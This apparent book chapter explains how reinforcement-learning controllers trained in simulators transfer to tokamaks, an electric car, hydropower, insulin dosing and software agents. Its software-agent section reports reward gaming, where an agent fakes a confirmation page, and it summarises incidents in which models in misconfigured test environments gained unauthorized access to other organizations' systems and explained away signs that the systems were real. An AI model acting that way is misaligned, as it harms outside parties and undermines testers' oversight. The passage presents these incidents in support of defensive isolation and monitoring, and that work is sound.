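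Real sensor readings differ from the data that researchers train on. After a discharge, software can combine all the measurements into a careful reconstruction, but a live controller gets only quick, noisy estimates. *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026) addresses this with a converter that turns the reconstructed signals into imitations of the live ones, so the policy trains on the kind of data it will receive.

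### An electric car that follows a path

It is illegal to let an untrained policy drive in traffic, and even on a closed track its first attempts could wreck the car. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin*, Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to steer a small electric car along a given path. A conventional controller handles the speed.

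They followed a sequence of tests that is standard in the car industry:

1. *Model-in-the-loop*: the policy and the car are both programs, so a team can try many paths and faults at no risk.
2. *Hardware-in-the-loop*: the policy runs on the car's real control computer, connected to real actuator parts, while the rest of the car is still simulated. This can reveal delays and software faults that an ordinary simulation leaves out.
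3. *Vehicle-in-the-loop*: the policy steers the real car on a closed site, in this case a parking lot in Leuven.

Voogd and colleagues compared two car simulators. The simple one treats the car as a bicycle whose wheels never slip. The detailed one is a digital twin that models 15 kinds of motion and uses measured properties of the actual car, including its suspension and tires. Training for 100,000 steps took 11.7 hours in the twin and 42 minutes in the simple model. During training, they varied the twin's mass, center of gravity, wheelbase, suspension and tire stiffness.

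The researchers also added paths recorded from the real car driving around the parking lot, while the simulator still calculated how the car responded to steering. When training switched from artificial paths to recorded ones, the average reward dropped sharply before recovering. The artificial paths had been smoother and free of noise, and some required movements that no car could make.

The table gives the average distance from the path. All the simulated tests used the detailed model.

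| How the policy was trained | Error in simulation | Error on the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model, recorded paths included | 17.5 cm | 49 cm |
| Detailed model, recorded paths included | 26.3 cm | 35 cm |
| Detailed model, artificial paths only | 62.1 cm | 52.5 cm |

A team that relied on the simulated test would have chosen the wrong policy. The policy trained with the simple model performed best even in the detailed simulator, but its error on individual real paths was 1.6 to 4.8 times as large as in simulation. For the policy trained on the detailed model and recorded paths, the ratio was 1.1 to 1.6. Voogd and colleagues suggest that the varied training made this policy somewhat less accurate but more robust, a trade-off that brings no benefit in a simulator with fixed settings.

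The evidence for the detailed model is suggestive but not strong. The real tests covered only four paths, and the policy from the simple model has no result for one. On the other three, the average errors are 34 and 49 cm, and the whole difference comes from two paths. The errors also varied a lot within each test. Voogd and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study of robot navigation found the opposite, that simpler simulators transfer better. Both findings could be right, since tire slip probably matters more to a car than to a slow indoor robot.

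In several trials, the real car's steering wheel locked at random, a fault the simulator evidently lacked. The policy usually recovered and returned to the path, even though it had never practiced this situation. Its failures to recover did no harm because the lot was empty, but on a road they could kill someone, so the policy would need a backup that doesn't depend on the same steering motor.

### A pumped-storage power plant

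A pumped-storage plant stores energy by pumping water uphill and recovers it by letting the water flow back down through a turbine. Before the machine can start pumping, compressed air has to push the water away from its *runner*, the wheel with the blades. Operators also clear the runner this way when the machine spins without water to help stabilize the grid. As wind and solar power grow, plants have to switch between modes more often, so it helps to clear the runner quickly and with little air.

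Tubeuf, Birkelbach and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing the Flexibility of Hydropower with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for this job and reported results only from simulation. Trial and error on the plant itself could damage parts or exhaust the compressor, and they knew of no earlier case of anyone deploying reinforcement learning on infrastructure this critical.

The control task is very simple. Once a second, the policy receives the water level and its own previous action, and chooses whether to blow air. It receives a reward while the runner is clear of water. It receives penalties for the air it uses, for drag on the shaft and for every switch of the valve, since frequent switching makes the operation less stable. An episode lasts up to 600 seconds and ends early with a large penalty if the policy uses too much air.

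A conventional controller already does this job by starting to blow when the water rises to an upper threshold and stopping when it falls to a lower one. Before training, Tubeuf and colleagues had the learner estimate the value of each action from this controller's behavior. The learner then earned a return of 73.7 in its first episodes, compared with −11.3 for a learner that started from scratch. Some of that advantage may come from a lower rate of random actions, which the method allows because the learner already has a reasonable strategy.

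Both learners found the best strategy after about 25 episodes, so the teacher improved early performance but did not shorten training. On a real machine, 25 episodes would take about four hours, and avoiding the worst early ones could prevent damage to the turbine. The final policy did slightly better than the existing controller because it let the water rise and fall further before switching the valve. Tubeuf and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer could have achieved the same result by adjusting the two thresholds.

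Nobody had compared the simulator with a real machine, so what it missed is unknown. It used a few simple relations between air volume, water level and drag, and Tubeuf and colleagues call it a trivial model. They planned to build an accurate twin of a small pump turbine in their laboratory, train a neural network policy in the twin, limit the actions the policy could take and only then connect it to the turbine. The laboratory machine is a sensible intermediate step, but every hydropower plant has its own design, so a policy that works in the laboratory would still need a new or at least recalibrated twin for each site.

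### Blood glucose

In type 1 diabetes, the body no longer makes insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Many patients wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, and a program adjusts the dose. Too little insulin damages the body over time, while too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours, so a learner can't try random doses on a person.

Good patient simulators exist, and the best known, the UVA/Padova simulator, predicts each virtual patient's glucose level from insulin doses and meals. According to *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration accepts it as a substitute for animal tests when developers design a glucose controller. That does not make it a substitute for trials on people.

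*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* used this simulator to test a controller that learns from people's stated preferences, but both the patients and their feedback were simulated. An episode ends if glucose leaves the range from 10 to 1,000 milligrams per deciliter, beyond which the harm would be life-threatening. Doctors usually aim for about 70 to 180, so a policy can complete every simulated episode and still be a dangerous treatment. A useful safety cost has to count the time glucose spends outside the doctors' target range.

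Differences between people are the biggest obstacle. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers one patient's glucose by 30 milligrams per deciliter and another's by 60. If both start at 210, three units would bring the first patient down to a healthy 120 but the second down to 30, which is an emergency. One person's response also changes with exercise, illness and stress. A policy can learn to recognize how a patient responds, but the effects of a dose take hours to appear, and the policy may have given several more doses by then. The controller in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* therefore receives averages of glucose and insulin going back four hours.

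*End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) makes a strong case against training in a patient simulator. Simple controllers have few settings, so they can't adapt closely to a simulator's errors, and testing them in one carries limited risk. Reinforcement learning by trial and error is far more flexible, and the paper warns that such algorithms "explicitly aim at overfitting the simulator" and can be particularly risky in real life.

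Its alternative is to train on recordings from a commercial insulin system that patients already use. The learner never experiments on anyone and can adapt to each patient without a simulator, which avoids the simulator's errors. However, the recordings don't include the effects of doses the existing system never gave.

Testing a new policy on those recordings is also hard. Suppose the existing system picks one of two doses at random every five minutes, and the new policy would pick the larger one 60% of the time instead of 50%. Each of the day's 288 decisions multiplies the average squared weight by 1.04. By the end of the day it is about 80,000, so 80,000 recorded days would be roughly as informative as one day with the new policy. Unless the change is tiny or the period is short, a team needs a trial with volunteers, supervised by doctors who can stop the policy and treat low blood sugar.

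### Software agents

A *software agent* is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by clicking, typing and running commands. If it learned by trial and error on live systems, it could delete records, send messages to strangers or spend real money. Developers can instead have it practice on replicas, such as a copy of an online shop with invented customers, an office program full of made-up documents, or a group of virtual computers that imitates a company's network.

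A typical training episode begins when the computer restores the replica from a saved copy and gives the agent a task, such as changing the delivery date of an order. The agent acts until it finishes or runs out of time. A checking program then inspects the shop's database and gives a reward if the date is correct. It can also give a penalty for side effects, such as a change to another customer's order. The next episode starts from the same saved copy, so even if the agent destroys the whole database, the damage takes only moments to undo.

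In one respect, software is the easiest of the five applications to simulate. A replica can run the same code as the original, so a button does exactly the same thing in both. No tokamak simulator matches its reactor that closely. The differences between a software replica and the real system come from everything around the program. A replica of an online shop has no real customers to complain, its payment service is a stand-in, and its prices stay the same until someone updates them. Real websites also change their layout without warning, which is a form of drift. If nobody puts a fraudulent message in the replica's inbox, an agent may learn that every message is harmless.

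The checking program can be faulty too. If it checks only for a confirmation page, the agent may learn to produce that page without changing the order. Developers therefore need to check what the agent changed and test it on replicas it didn't train on.

A software agent's replica must also be isolated from outside systems. The agent sends it the same commands it would send to a live system, so if even one connection is left open, a command sent during training can cause real harm. A simulated robot arm doesn't pose this risk, because its commands only change numbers in a computer's memory.

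In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents of this kind. They occurred in security tests, not in training, in environments built by an outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and they gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic concluded that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

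The instruction gave no protection and probably made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as practice targets. The testers also couldn't rely on the models to notice the mistake. Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. One model stopped when it realized they were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the situation. Newer models showed less of this behavior in Anthropic's later tests, but still showed some. Those tests were also simulations, so Anthropic is cautious about what they predict for real systems.

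Isolation therefore has to come from the network. The replica should have no route to the internet and contain no working passwords for outside services. Before each run, an automatic check can try to reach an outside address from the replica and cancel the run if it connects. A separate monitor should watch for outgoing connections, because settings can change after the check. Anthropic found the incidents only afterward, and its widest search covered about 481 million records of model activity.

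Testers sometimes give a model internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude model with such access took unauthorized actions. A live connection makes a test more realistic, but the test then needs the same protection as any other trial on a real system.

### Why some cases are easier

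The plasma results look surprising given the simulation lemma. One second of control on TCV takes 10,000 decisions. Under the lemma, guaranteeing a loss of at most 5% over that many steps would require a simulator that misplaces at most 1/400,000 of the probability at each step. A simulator that leaves out the movement of heat is surely much less accurate than that.

The simulator was still good enough because the effects of each decision fade quickly. Degrave and colleagues discounted future rewards by 0.99 per step, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, or 10 milliseconds. Subbotin and colleagues used longer steps and a stronger discount, which gave the same horizon in milliseconds. The policy measures the plasma again long before then, so it can correct a small error in the simulator's prediction before the error grows. A task's difficulty therefore depends less on the number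 of decisions than on how long a mistake goes unnoticed and whether the policy can still undo it.

By that standard, glucose control is much harder, even though it involves far fewer decisions per second. Insulin can't be taken back out of the body, and its effect is still developing hours after the dose. Software agents can correct some mistakes at once, such as a typing error, but they can't unsend a message. Their tasks can also be very long. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed, single runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

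Well-understood physics helps by giving the simulator a reliable core. The equations for magnetic fields are the same in every tokamak, and the largest errors on DIII-D came from heat and edge currents, which the simulator or the training treated crudely. An engineer can also list most of the uncertain parameters and vary them in simulation. That is harder for a person with diabetes, because the list would have to include meals, sleep and the start of a cold, or for a software agent on the open internet, where it would have to include the behavior of every other user.

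An existing safe controller helped in several ways. In the tokamaks it formed the plasma and kept control until the chosen moment, when the learned policy took over. In the hydropower simulation it served as a teacher, and in glucose control it supplies the recordings. But a good existing controller leaves less room for improvement. On EXL-50U the learned policy was about as accurate as the old one, and at the hydropower plant adjusting two thresholds would have worked as well as the learned policy. Among these examples, the case for reinforcement learning is probably strongest for the unusual plasma shapes on TCV, because each new shape would have taken a lot of engineering with a conventional controller.

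Five cases can't show how much each of these factors matters, especially since the easy conditions tend to occur together. The same system can also run in different surroundings. The electric car was an easy case in the parking lot, with familiar physics, a known path and nobody in the way. In city traffic, it would have to deal with pedestrians and other drivers, whose behavior is much harder to simulate than a tire's.
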